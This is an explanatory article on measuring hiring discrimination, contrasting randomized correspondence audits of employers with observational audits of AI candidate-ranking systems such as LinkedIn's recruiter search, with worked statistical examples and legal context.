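# Matched-application audits of hiring discrimination and observational audits of AI ranking systems

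## What do the two kinds of audit measure?

A hiring audit checks, from the outside, whether employers or the software they use treat job candidates differently by race, sex or another protected trait. The two main kinds are correspondence audits and observational audits. In a correspondence audit, researchers send employers fictitious written applications that are alike except for a randomly assigned group signal, usually a name, and compare the replies. Social scientists developed this method in the 1960s to study human employers. In an observational audit, researchers record how a system treats real people, without choosing or changing its inputs. Auditors of an AI ranking system, which finds candidates for a job and lists them in order, can often run only observational audits. Both kinds produce a gap between groups, but the two gaps are different quantities, and inferring one from the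 other requires extra assumptions.

### From matched actors to matched letters

The correspondence audit grew out of tests with live people, whose history Riach and Rich (2002) tell in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*. In the late 1960s the British researcher Daniel tested for racial discrimination in English housing and employment with matched pairs of professional actors. But even trained people cannot behave identically in an interview. In 1969 Jowell and Prescott-Clarke answered advertised vacancies with pairs of letters instead of actors. The letters matched in qualifications and experience but could not be exact copies, because employers would have noticed. Researchers who use this method alternate the letter styles evenly between the groups so that style does not favor either one.

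Correspondence audits give tighter control than in-person audits but follow less of the hiring process. In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2016) explain that an in-person audit can run through to a job offer, whereas a correspondence audit stops at the callback, a positive reply such as an invitation to interview. They also count more than 80 field experiments on discrimination in labor and housing markets since 2000, in 23 countries. For *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) sent applications to automotive firms in the United States. Among applicants with no work experience, those with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names.

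### An audit of a search tool

Recruiters use LinkedIn Talent Search to find possible hires among LinkedIn's members. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) audited it without the company's permission or knowledge. Using Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that costs $170 a month, they ran 78 queries and recorded the rankings of about 26,000 real candidates. They inferred each candidate's gender from the first name. For the queries where they could collect the whole list, they compared the share of women near the top with the share in the full list. Women were under-represented among the first 25 results in nearly all of these searches, but the difference had mostly disappeared by about the hundredth result.

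The auditors could not put a man's name on one of these women's profiles and run the search again. They tried to create synthetic profiles for controlled experiments, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks hindered them.

### How a ranking system produces its list

Most large systems of this kind work in stages. The first is retrieval, in which the software selects a pool of candidates who fit the query. LinkedIn's recruiter search picks its pool from hundreds of millions of members, according to Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. The next stage is scoring, in which machine-learned models score the people in the pool and sort them by score. The score covers more than qualifications. *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (2018) describes a search for mutual interest, in which the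 key measure of success is whether a candidate replies positively to a recruiter's message.

The last stage re-orders the sorted list to satisfy a further rule. Geyik and colleagues describe a rule based on gender. The system calculates the shares of men and women among everyone who meets the search criteria, and tries to keep those shares at every depth of the list. If women make up 40 percent of the qualified pool, four of the first ten results should be women. When one gender is about to fall below its required share, the algorithm picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that gender. Otherwise it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that has not yet reached its maximum.

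That account is several years old, and Behzad and colleagues warn that the recruiter tool may have changed since. LinkedIn's search for ordinary members has changed. Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search At LinkedIn*, describe a pipeline that interprets the query, retrieves candidates by meaning, re-ranks the top 250 with a small language model and then applies business rules. When people search for people, that model also uses past clicks and the number of connections the searcher shares with each person, so two searchers can get different lists from the same query. Retrieval can also take two passes, as in *Efficient GPU Retrieval for Semantic Search* (Das, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), where the system scores every profile roughly and then re-scores a smaller set exactly. The models are new, but the search still retrieves, scores and re-orders candidates, and an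 outside auditor sees only the final list.

### One candidate, two outcomes

It is easier to explain what either audit measures by starting with a single application to a single employer. Let *a* be a typically male name and *b* a typically female one. Y(a) is the outcome under the man's name and Y(b) the outcome under the woman's, with 1 for a callback and 0 for none. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. If Y(a) = 1 and Y(b) = 0, the application loses a callback because of the woman's name. If the two are equal, the name makes no difference. The employer reads the application once, under one name, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes.

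Sending a second, matched letter to the same employer does not quite solve this problem, since each letter still carries only one name. But researchers can estimate an average over many applications. If they assign the names at random, the callback rate for each name estimates the rate that all the applications would have received under that name.

The same notation works for a search tool. Y could be 1 if a candidate appears in the first 25 results, or it could be the candidate's rank. Rank also depends on who else is in the pool, so we assume for now that the other candidates stay the same.

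The two kinds of audit measure different outcomes. Matched-application audits measure callbacks, which are employers' decisions, though software may have influenced them. Observational audits of ranking systems measure a candidate's place in a list, which the software assigns before any recruiter has made a decision.

### Why the treatment is the perceived trait

We can sensibly speak of the same letter under another name, but it is much less clear that we can speak of the same person with another race. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, cite the statistical refrain "no causation without manipulation", which means that an effect is well defined only if somebody could, at least in principle, change the cause. Nobody can change a person's race. If someone had been of another race from birth, their schooling and early jobs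 might well have been different too, and it is hard to say which of those differences belong in the comparison.

The usual solution is to treat the perceived trait as the cause. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, argue that this also settles when the treatment happens. In *Causation and Manipulation, V*, Greiner (2006) places it at the moment a specific decision-maker first perceives the trait. A degree earned years earlier comes before that moment, so an auditor can hold it constant. Greiner thinks the approach works for one firm in a lawsuit but fails for "the set of all employers in the United States", which has no single moment of perception. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* raises the deeper objection that people often perceive race and other relevant features together, so nobody can cleanly vary race alone.

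Timing matters because most decisions follow earlier ones. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a prosecutor who decides whether to bring charges after reading the arresting officer's report. The officer's perception of race may have influenced the report, but the prosecutor's perception comes later, so a study of the prosecutor alone takes the report as given. Hiring also involves earlier decisions. Teachers and previous employers make theirs long before a recruiter opens a candidate's profile, and a search tool retrieves candidates before it scores them. A study of the last step doesn't measure the effects of the earlier ones.

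Software does not perceive candidates in the ordinary sense, so for a ranking system the treatment has to be a change to the name, the photograph or a gender field in the candidate's record. Different stages of the system may use different signals. In LinkedIn's 2019 design, the re-ordering step explicitly used gender, so changing the gender field could move a candidate up or down even if the scoring model did not use it.

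### Direct effect, adjusted gap and raw gap

Write G for a candidate's group, X for the features the auditor has on record, and E for an average. Then:

- Direct effect = E[Y(b) − Y(a)]. This is the average change in outcome from changing the group signal alone, while every other input stays the same.
- Adjusted gap = the sum, over every value x of the recorded features, of Pr(X = x) × (E[Y | G = b, X = x] − E[Y | G = a, X = x]). This compares the groups among people with the same recorded features, then averages over the pool.
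- Raw gap = E[Y | G = b] − E[Y | G = a]. This is the plain difference between the groups, with no adjustment.

The two kinds of audit can produce widely different measurements, as in this invented example. A search returns 200 candidates, half of them women. The software shortlists everyone with at least ten years' experience who replied to a recruiter's message in the past year. It never uses names or sex. The auditor can see candidates' experience but has no record of the messages.

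| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years' experience or more | 36 of 60 shortlisted | 16 of 40 shortlisted |
| Less than ten years | 0 of 40 shortlisted | 0 of 60 shortlisted |
| Whole pool | 36 of 100 shortlisted | 16 of 100 shortlisted |

The raw gap is 20 percentage points against women. Among experienced candidates, the system shortlists 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, and among the rest there is no gap. Each experience band holds half the pool, so the adjusted gap is 10 points. The direct effect is zero, because changing the name on a profile never changes the result. The adjusted gap differs from the direct effect because the system uses a hidden feature, one the auditor does not observe. This feature is plausible, given how much weight LinkedIn has put on candidates' replies to recruiters.

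People can be treated unfairly even when the direct effect is zero. Women in the invented pool may have answered fewer messages because recruiters wrote to fewer of them. Bohren and colleagues tested a similar case with recommendation letters. They put male or female names on fictitious resumes and had a language model write a letter for each. The wording of the letters differed markedly by gender. Hiring managers then rated the applications. Male names with the letters written for men drew wages 21 percent higher than female names with the letters written for women. When both names came with the men's letters, the difference shrank to insignificance. A standard correspondence audit makes only that last comparison, so it would have correctly found little or no direct effect but missed the larger disparity caused by the letters.

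Bohren and colleagues' experiment with automotive firms supports the same conclusion. The racial gap in callbacks was 4 points among applicants with some experience and 13 among beginners. But discrimination against beginners also makes it harder for Black applicants to get that experience. When the researchers included this effect, direct discrimination made up only about half of the total in the second round of hiring.

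### The match with US law

US employment law recognizes two kinds of discrimination claim, which roughly correspond to these quantities. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Greiner (2007) noted in *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics* that the words "because of" call for a causal inquiry, and Gaebler and colleagues find a close match between disparate treatment and the direct effect of a perceived trait. The match is inexact because the legal concept also involves intent, and an average difference in callbacks does not show anyone's motive.

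Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* sets out a three-step test. The plaintiff first shows that a practice has a disparate effect, for which a raw gap is the natural evidence. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that does less harm. The employer's defense shifts the argument toward an adjusted gap, but only some adjustments are relevant. Bohren and colleagues tie disparate impact to differences in treatment between equally productive workers, a narrower comparison than between workers who match on everything in a database. In the invented pool, a disparate-treatment claim would have little evidence behind it, while a disparate-impact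 claim would depend on whether answering recruiters' messages is related to the job.

The legal status of disparate impact is disputed. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, had been interpreting the Civil Rights Act's disparate-impact provisions unconstitutionally. The opinion may change which cases federal agencies pursue, but it does not end liability under the statute or under state and local law, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026).

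### The missing comparison

A correspondence audit estimates the direct effect by design, because the researchers write the applications and assign the names. An observational audit starts from the raw gap. Behzad and colleagues measured a version of this gap by comparing the top of each list with the whole list. That comparison leaves out anything that happened during retrieval. The candidate cards they collected show education, experience and skills, which is enough to calculate some kind of adjusted gap. The cards do not include LinkedIn's estimate of how likely a candidate is to reply, and the auditors could not see in Recruiter Lite who was looking for work. To estimate a direct effect from either the raw or the adjusted gap, an auditor has to make assumptions about the missing information.

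The assumption matters because the figures in the table are consistent with more than one direct effect. Suppose the software instead ignores messages and marks down experienced women, so that it shortlists 60 percent of experienced candidates with men's names and 40 percent of those with women's names. The direct effect would then be 10 points across the pool instead of zero, but every figure in the table would stay the same.

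## What does sending matched applications guarantee?

A researcher who writes the applications and assigns the names at random avoids the ambiguity in the invented search pool, because anything else employers care about is equally likely to appear under either name. The difference in callback rates is then an unbiased estimate of the name's direct effect, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions of the random assignment.

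### Why random names are enough

Suppose a researcher has written four job applications, each to a different employer, and will put distinctively white names on two and distinctively Black names on the other two. The table lists what each employer would do with either kind of name. In a real experiment, the researcher would see only one of these two outcomes for each employer.

| Application | With a white name | With a Black name |
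|---|---|---|
| 1 | Callback | Callback |
| 2 | Callback | No callback |
| 3 | No callback | No callback |
| 4 | No callback | No callback |

Two of the four applications would get a callback under a white name and one of the four under a Black name, so the direct effect is a gap of 25 percentage points. There are six ways to choose which two applications get the white names. If applications 1 and 2 get them, the researcher sees a gap of 100 points. Choosing 1 and 3, or 1 and 4, gives 50 points. Choosing 2 and 3, or 2 and 4, gives zero, and choosing 3 and 4 gives a gap of 50 points in favor of Black names. None of the six results equals the direct effect, but they average exactly 25 points. With thousands of applications instead of four, one random assignment will usually give a gap close to the average.

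In the general case, there are n applications, and Yᵢ(w) and Yᵢ(b) are the outcomes of application i under a white name and a Black name.

1. The quantity of interest is the average of Yᵢ(w) − Yᵢ(b) over all n applications.
2. Every application has the same chance of getting a white name. The white-named applications are therefore a random sample of all n, and their expected callback rate is the average of Yᵢ(w) over all n.
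3. By the same reasoning, the expected callback rate of the Black-named applications is the average of Yᵢ(b) over all n.
4. Subtracting one from the other gives the quantity in step 1.

These steps do not depend on why employers call people back. Employers may weigh experience sensibly, dislike a typeface or pick at random, and they may use software to do it. The researcher does not have to list or measure these reasons. An observational auditor does not have this protection against hidden features.

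The argument does require one assumption about employers, that a callback for one application doesn't depend on the names on the others. An employer who phones the first qualified applicant and ignores everyone after that would violate it. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) looked for this kind of interference in data from earlier experiments. In one, Nunley and colleagues had sent four applications to each of 2,305 job listings for new college graduates in the United States. The racial mix of the other three applications had no significant effect on whether an employer called back a given application. In another, from Mexico City, employers received eight applications each, and the order of the callbacks was consistent with employers judging each application separately. These tests could miss a small effect, but they make a large one unlikely at this scale.

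The estimate also applies only to the applications the researcher sent and the jobs they went to. If a study samples only entry-level jobs, randomly assigning names to the applications does not make its estimate representative of all jobs.

### What matching adds

Randomly assigning names to applications makes the estimate of the name's effect unbiased, even if each employer receives only one application. Matching alone doesn't ensure this, because the applications may still differ in ways that line up with the names. If a researcher sent two nearly identical letters to each employer but always put the white name on the better-looking one, the estimate would include the effect of the layout as well as the name.

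Sending both names to the same job mainly improves precision. Some employers call almost everyone and others call no one. If the two names go to different employers, one name may happen to reach more of the employers that call often. Comparing the names within each job removes that source of error.

Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 pairs, each with one white-named and one Black-named application. Employers call both applicants in 150 pairs, only the white-named applicant in 90, only the Black-named applicant in 60, and neither in 700. The callback rates are 24 percent and 21 percent, a gap of 3 points. To find the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, score each pair as 1 if the employer calls only the white-named applicant, −1 if only the Black-named applicant, and 0 otherwise:

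- Average score = (90 − 60) / 1,000 = 0.03
- Variance of the scores = (90 + 60) / 1,000 − 0.03² = 0.1491
- Standard error = √(0.1491 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 points

An analyst who ignored the pairs would treat the data as two separate groups of 1,000:

- Standard error = √((0.24 × 0.76 + 0.21 × 0.79) / 1,000) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points

The estimated gap is 3 points with or without the pairs. With them, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 points, while without them it runs from −0.7 to 6.7, which includes zero. An experiment without pairs would need about 2,300 applications in each group to be as precise as these 1,000 pairs.

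Real experiments show a similar gain. In Germany, Leo Kaas and Christian Manger sent employers pairs of applications with German and Turkish names. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Schlechtere Chancen für Fatih Yildiz* (2012) gives the number of pairs with each result. The standard errors below come from applying the same formulas to those counts.

| | Invented example | Kaas and Manger |
|---|---|---|
| Both applicants called | 150 | 134 |
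| Only the white or German name called | 90 | 75 |
| Only the Black or Turkish name called | 60 | 49 |
| Neither called | 700 | 270 |
| Gap | 3.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Standard error using the pairs | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Standard error ignoring the pairs | 1.9 points | 3.0 points |

The German gap is more than twice its standard error only because the applications were paired. Researchers usually accept a gap of that size, relative to its standard error, as evidence of a real difference.

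*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports a large experiment that used both methods on the same applications. Each pair had one application with a white name and one with a Black name. The experiment also randomized applicants' sex, but without balancing it within pairs or jobs, so a job could receive from zero to eight applications from women. About half of all applications had Black names, and about half had women's names. Both estimates were unbiased, but the standard error was 0.17 points for the racial gap and 0.30 points for the sex gap. At that ratio, measuring the racial gap as precisely without pairing would have taken about three times as many applications.

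### Average gaps in large experiments

The modern correspondence audit dates from Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" They applied to 1,112 job openings in Boston and Chicago, sending each employer two applications with white-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names. According to Kline and Walters, the callback rate was 9.4 percent for white-sounding names and 6.3 percent for Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.1 points with a standard error of 0.7. Many later researchers have also sent a few applications to each of a large number of jobs.

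Kline, Rose and Walters wanted to learn about particular companies, so they applied to the same ones repeatedly. They started with the Fortune 500 and kept 108 companies that regularly posted entry-level jobs in many places and had hiring websites the researchers could use. Together these companies employed about 15 million people. The researchers chose up to 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent each job up to four pairs of applications, usually a day or two apart. They randomized the names, work histories, schools and resume layouts. If a company required a personality test, they gave answers that would pass.

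The researchers sent more than 83,000 applications, and employers contacted 24 percent of the applicants within 30 days. Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9 percent of the Black contact rate. By chance, the Black-named applications were slightly more likely to list an associate degree (48.5 percent against 47.6 percent). Random assignment does not prevent such imbalances in a single experiment, but the standard error allows for them. In this case, the degree also had no detectable effect on contact.

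The 9 percent difference that Kline and colleagues found is small next to earlier results. They cite a review of American experiments in which white applicants typically received 36 percent more callbacks than Black applicants. Much of the contrast comes from the unusually high contact rate in their own experiment. In percentage points, their gap is close to the 2.6 that Nunley and colleagues found and not far below Bertrand and Mullainathan's 3.1.

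The largest recent experiment in Germany found much wider gaps, though it measured replies to inquiries rather than to applications. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers at the University of Siegen (2025) sent more than 50,000 inquiries about apprenticeships from fictitious pupils about to finish school. Companies answered about 67 percent of those with German names, 56 to 58 percent with Russian names, 54 percent with Hebrew names and 51 to 52 percent with Turkish names. For Arabic names, the rate was 44 percent for boys and 37 percent for girls. Very good grades made no significant difference. The gap varied greatly by sector. In industry and the skilled trades, companies answered 58 percent of inquiries with German names and 22 percent with Arabic names, while in public administration the rates were 76 and 70 percent.

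*Looking for a job as a (non-)minority teenager* (2024), the study's registration in the AEA RCT Registry, defines the main outcome as any reply not sent by a machine, so a polite rejection counted the same as an invitation. The researchers randomized the names within each industry and federal state, which allows an unbiased comparison between German and foreign names in the same campaign. But they ran three campaigns, and the registration lists different names for each. The first covered only cities and used German, Turkish and Russian names. The second covered the whole country and used German, Israeli and Arab names, and the third used German and Turkish names. The low rate for Arabic names compared with Turkish ones may therefore partly reflect when and where the researchers sent the inquiries.

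A similar limit applies to an American experiment on where discrimination is worst. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) analyzed 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates, which the team had sent in 2016 and 2017, four to each of 9,220 job advertisements. The names were assigned at random but not balanced within each advertisement, so some employers received no Black names. The researchers compared applicants within each advertisement and, like Kline and Walters, found no sign that a callback depended on the names on the other applications.

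When they planned the experiment, they also allowed for the fact that four applications to one employer carry less information than four sent to different employers. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (k − 1) × ICC, where k is the number of applications per job and ICC is the share of the variation in callbacks that comes from differences between jobs. With k = 4 and an assumed ICC of 0.30, the multiplier is 1.9. This is cautious, because the formula suits experiments in which every application to a job carries the same kind of name. When names vary within a job, the similarity between an employer's decisions makes the comparison more precise, as it does with pairs.

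In management jobs, callback rates for Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men were 18 to 28 percent lower than for white men. The gap between Black and white men was 5.1 percentage points in management and 1.7 in office and administrative support. Each gap is causal because the researchers randomized the names within each kind of job. They couldn't randomize which jobs were in management, so the difference between the two gaps is observational. Management jobs may also differ in pay, in the kinds of firms that offer them and in who else applies.

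Braun and colleagues think the gap is wider where employers rely more on subjective judgment and narrower where they can check applicants against fixed criteria. To test this, they used credentials they had also assigned at random. In jobs with little room for judgment, an internship in sales and client contact narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and a combination of programming and data-analysis skills narrowed it by 3.7 points. In jobs with more room for judgment, neither credential narrowed the gap. This is better evidence than the comparison of occupations because random assignment shows the credentials' causal effect on the gap within each group of jobs, though why that effect differs between the two groups is still an observational question.

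### From the market to the firm

An average can hide discrimination in opposite directions. Kline and colleagues found almost no average difference in contact rates between men and women, but some companies favored men and others favored women. The standard deviation of the gender gap across companies was 2.7 percentage points. For the racial gap it was 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average racial gap.

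The companies' measured gaps would vary by chance even if every company behaved identically. To get these figures, the researchers therefore took the variance of the measured gaps and subtracted the part that sampling error would produce. As a check, they compared each company's gap in one wave of the experiment with its gap in the others, and its gap in one state with its gap elsewhere. Chance errors in separate samples are unrelated, so a gap that repeats across samples must come from the company. Both checks gave nearly the same amount of variation as the subtraction.

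Racial discrimination was concentrated in relatively few companies. The 20% of companies with the widest racial gaps in contact rates accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Gaps were especially wide at companies that sell or service cars. They tended to be narrower at more profitable companies and at those that contacted applicants from a central office, but these correlations do not show that centralizing recruitment would reduce discrimination.

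Identifying which companies discriminate is harder than measuring how much discrimination varies across companies. Testing 108 fair companies at the usual 5 percent level would, on average, wrongly accuse about five of them. The researchers therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are wrong.

The method starts with each company's p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the company did not discriminate. Among fair companies, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 45 percent of them should be above 0.55. The published estimate implies that 19 companies had p-values that high. Even if all 19 were fair, there would be only about 19 / 0.45 = 42 fair companies, or 39 percent of the 108.

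The 23 companies with the smallest p-values all had values of 0.0257 or less. About 42 × 0.0257 = 1.1 fair companies should fall at or below that value by chance, which is 4.7 percent of 23 and just within the 5 percent limit. Kline and colleagues could therefore classify the 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, with about one expected mistake. Six of the 23 were among the eight car dealers and car-service companies in the experiment. Together, the 23 accounted for nearly 40 percent of the contacts lost to racial discrimination.

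The number of companies depends partly on the type of test. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which can detect only discrimination against Black applicants. This choice had some support, since they found no evidence that any company favored Black names. With two-tailed tests, which can detect discrimination in either direction, only eight companies met the same standard. Other ways of estimating the share of fair companies changed the one-tailed count less, to between 20 and 35. None of these choices affects the average gap of 2.1 points.

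A company-wide gap also does not mean that every manager discriminates. Across the whole experiment, the researchers could show only that there was discrimination against Black names in at least 7 percent of jobs, and in at least 20 percent of jobs at the 23 companies.

### From the firm to a single employer

One pair of applications is very little evidence of whether an employer discriminates. In the invented experiment, 90 employers called only the white-named applicant and 60 called only the Black-named applicant. Employers who ignore race will sometimes call only one applicant, perhaps because one resume was a little better or arrived on a quieter day. Because the names are assigned at random, these employers are as likely to call only the white-named applicant as only the Black-named one, so they could account for roughly 60 of the 90 cases. An agency that investigated all 90 employers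 might be wrong about two-thirds of them.

Sending four applications to an employer may still give only weak evidence of discrimination. Suppose an employer receives two applications with white names and two with Black names, and calls back only the two white-named applicants. An employer who ignored race and called back two applicants would produce this result one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two applicants out of four. That probability is too high for the result to be strong evidence by conventional statistical standards.

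Kline and Walters learn more about each employer by using the results from all the others. Suppose 600 employers each call two of their four applicants. If none of them discriminated, about 100 would call both white-named applicants and neither Black-named one. If 250 do so, at least about 150 of them must be discriminating. Any single employer with this result is then much more suspect, because we know the result happens more often than it would by chance.

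They applied a more elaborate version of this reasoning to the real experiments. Of the employers who called both white-named applicants and neither Black-named one, they estimated that at least 72 percent were discriminating in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data and at least 85 percent in Nunley and colleagues' data. When they fitted a simpler model to the Nunley data, in which employers either discriminate or do not, the estimate was 62 percent. Random assignment gives the average gap without any model of employers, but the probability that a particular employer discriminates depends on a model, and here two reasonable approaches gave noticeably different answers.

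Kline and Walters used the simpler model to calculate what an agency could detect by sending more applications. In that model, 17 percent of employers discriminate against Black applicants, and they do so heavily. The agency investigates an employer only if the probability of discrimination is at least 80 percent. With four applications per employer, almost no employer reaches that threshold. With five white-named and five Black-named applications, the agency would catch about 7.5 percent of the discriminating employers and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2 percent of the others. If it gave the stronger resumes to the Black-named applicants, it would catch almost 10 percent with a similar error rate.

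Applied to 10,000 employers, the first of these ten-application designs would correctly identify about 130 of the 1,700 who discriminate and wrongly flag fewer than 17 of the 8,300 who do not. An agency could catch more by accepting weaker evidence, but false accusations add up quickly when most employers are innocent. With four applications per employer, a rule that wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent employers would produce more false accusations than correct ones. The ten-application design also requires an earlier, larger experiment to establish how common discrimination is.

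## What do matched applications fail to settle?

Because names are assigned at random, researchers can attribute a gap in callbacks to the names. But they can't tell from the gap why employers respond to a name, or whether they would respond the same way to a different resume. In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that this is a serious weakness, and that even a perfectly run correspondence audit could find a difference between two groups when employers have no bias against either.

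### Equal averages, unequal callbacks

*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) turns their argument into a model of an employer's decision. An applicant's productivity is made up of X, which is what the resume shows, and U, which is everything it leaves out, such as reliability or patience with customers. The researchers set X to the same value for both groups. The employer calls back anyone whose productivity seems to exceed a threshold, c. A biased employer also adds a penalty, γ (a negative number), to the perceived productivity of Black applicants.

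Suppose U averages zero in both groups and follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, but varies more in one group than in the other. Let σw and σb be its standard deviations among white and Black applicants, and let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The callback rates are then:

- White applicants: Φ((X − c) / σw)
- Black applicants: Φ((X + γ − c) / σb)

The table uses a threshold of 1, a standard deviation of 1.25 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants.

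| Value of the resume | White applicants | Black applicants, no penalty | Black applicants, penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2% | 15.9% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 78.8% | 84.1% | 78.8% |

With a weak resume, an applicant needs unusually good unseen traits to pass the threshold, and more white applicants have them because their unseen traits vary more. With a strong resume, only unusually bad unseen traits keep an applicant below the threshold, and more white applicants have those too. So an employer who doesn't penalize Black applicants still calls back fewer of them than white applicants when the resumes are weak, and more when they are strong. The last column shows the opposite error, where a researcher who sent only strong resumes would find identical callback rates and miss a real penalty.

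Researchers can't easily tell which of these situations they are in, because they don't see the real applicants their fictitious ones compete with. They also have reasons to make the resumes either stronger or weaker, since weak ones get few callbacks, which makes a gap harder to detect, and very strong ones may look overqualified. No one knows which group's unseen traits vary more. Neumark notes that some economists have found it plausible that Black applicants vary more, while Heckman suggested that wider variation among white applicants might explain the usual findings.

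The model has its own weakness. In a correspondence audit, employers learn nothing about U, so employers with the same beliefs and standards should all make the same decision about the same resume. The model can produce callback rates between 0 and 100 percent only if employers differ in some way. Neumark suggests that employers may guess randomly at the unseen traits, with a wider range of guesses for the more varied group, or that the same traits may be worth more at some firms than at others. The critique therefore depends on a particular assumption about how employers fill in what a resume leaves out.

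The randomization argument also still holds. In the first row of the table, changing a white name to a Black one cuts the chance of a callback from 21.2 to 15.9 percent. That drop is a direct effect of the name, but the researcher can't infer from it a general penalty against Black applicants or the gap that applicants with better resumes would face.

### Recovering the penalty

Neumark's remedy is to send resumes of different quality and measure how much better qualifications raise each group's callback rate. They raise it less for a group whose unseen traits vary more, because more of the outcome depends on those traits. The calculation below uses the callback rates for white applicants and for Black applicants who face the 0.2 penalty.

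1. Convert each callback rate into a distance from the threshold, in standard deviations. For white applicants, 21.2 and 78.8 percent become −0.8 and 0.8. For Black applicants, 11.5 and 78.8 percent become −1.2 and 0.8.
2. Moving from the weak resume to the strong one adds 1.6 to the white figure and 2.0 to the Black figure. If the better resume adds the same productivity in both groups, the Black standard deviation must be 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8 times the white one.
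3. Put the Black figure for the weak resume on the white scale: −1.2 × 0.8 = −0.96. The white figure is −0.8, so the penalty is 0.16 white standard deviations. Multiplying by 1.25 gives 0.2, the penalty built into the example.

Neumark does this with real data for many qualifications at once by fitting a heteroskedastic probit, a model of yes-or-no outcomes in which the unseen variation can differ by group. The model splits the racial gap into one part due to the penalty and another due to the difference in variance.

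The second step makes the key assumption that a qualification adds the same amount to perceived productivity whoever holds it. This assumption would fail if employers valued a degree less when a Black applicant held it. Better resumes would then help Black applicants less, and researchers using the method would wrongly attribute that difference to a wider spread in their unseen traits.

Researchers can partly test the assumption by varying several qualifications. If the groups differ only in variance, every qualification should lose or gain influence in the same proportion. For example, if experience counts 80 percent as much for Black applicants as for white ones, academic honors should too. Failing the test casts doubt on the assumption, but passing is weaker evidence for it, because data from employers who discounted all of a Black applicant's credentials equally would also pass. Neumark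 also simulated a case in which the assumption was false. The method's estimates still averaged zero when there was no penalty, and when there was one, they had the right direction but the wrong size.

### What the correction changes

Most correspondence audits don't vary resume quality enough for this method, but Bertrand and Mullainathan's did. Better resumes raised the callback rate for white names from 8.5 to 10.8 percent, but for Black names only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent. Under Neumark's assumption, this means unseen traits vary more among Black applicants. If the resumes were weak by employers' standards, that extra variation would have helped Black applicants, and the audit would understate the penalty they face.

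His estimates fit this account. The racial gap is 3.0 percentage points in an ordinary analysis. After the correction, the part due to the penalty is between 5.4 and 8.6 points, depending on which applicants and characteristics the analysis includes. The qualifications also pass the test of equal proportions. But the corrected estimates have standard errors of about 4 points, compared with less than 1 for the ordinary gap. The data are also consistent with equal variance in the two groups, in which case no correction is needed. These results are reasonable evidence that unequal variance did not create the gap, but much weaker evidence that the true penalty is twice as large.

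Neumark and Rich applied the correction to every earlier experiment they could find with suitable data, six on jobs and four on housing. The evidence of discrimination in housing remained. Just over half of the estimates for jobs fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. The table shows five of them, in percentage points. The last column gives the standard deviation of unseen traits in the first group divided by that in the comparison group.

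| Groups compared | Ordinary gap | Corrected gap | Standard error after correction | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern and Swedish names, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 | 2.4 | 1.03 |
| Chinese and English names, Canada | −5.3 | −13.1 | 4.6 | 1.46 |
| Pakistani and English names, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 | 7.8 | 0.97 |
| Turkish and Belgian names, Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 | 6.8 | 0.49 |
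| Malay and Chinese applicants, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 | 10.8 | 0.11 |

These results don't show that half of the discrimination in earlier experiments was spurious. For Pakistani names in Canada, the estimate barely changed and lost significance only because its standard error rose from 0.9 to 7.8 points. The Belgian result is a more serious challenge, since the sign changed and the data clearly rejected equal variance. The Malaysian result is doubtful because it implies that unseen traits vary nine times as much among Chinese applicants as among Malay ones, which may mean that the model fits those employers poorly.

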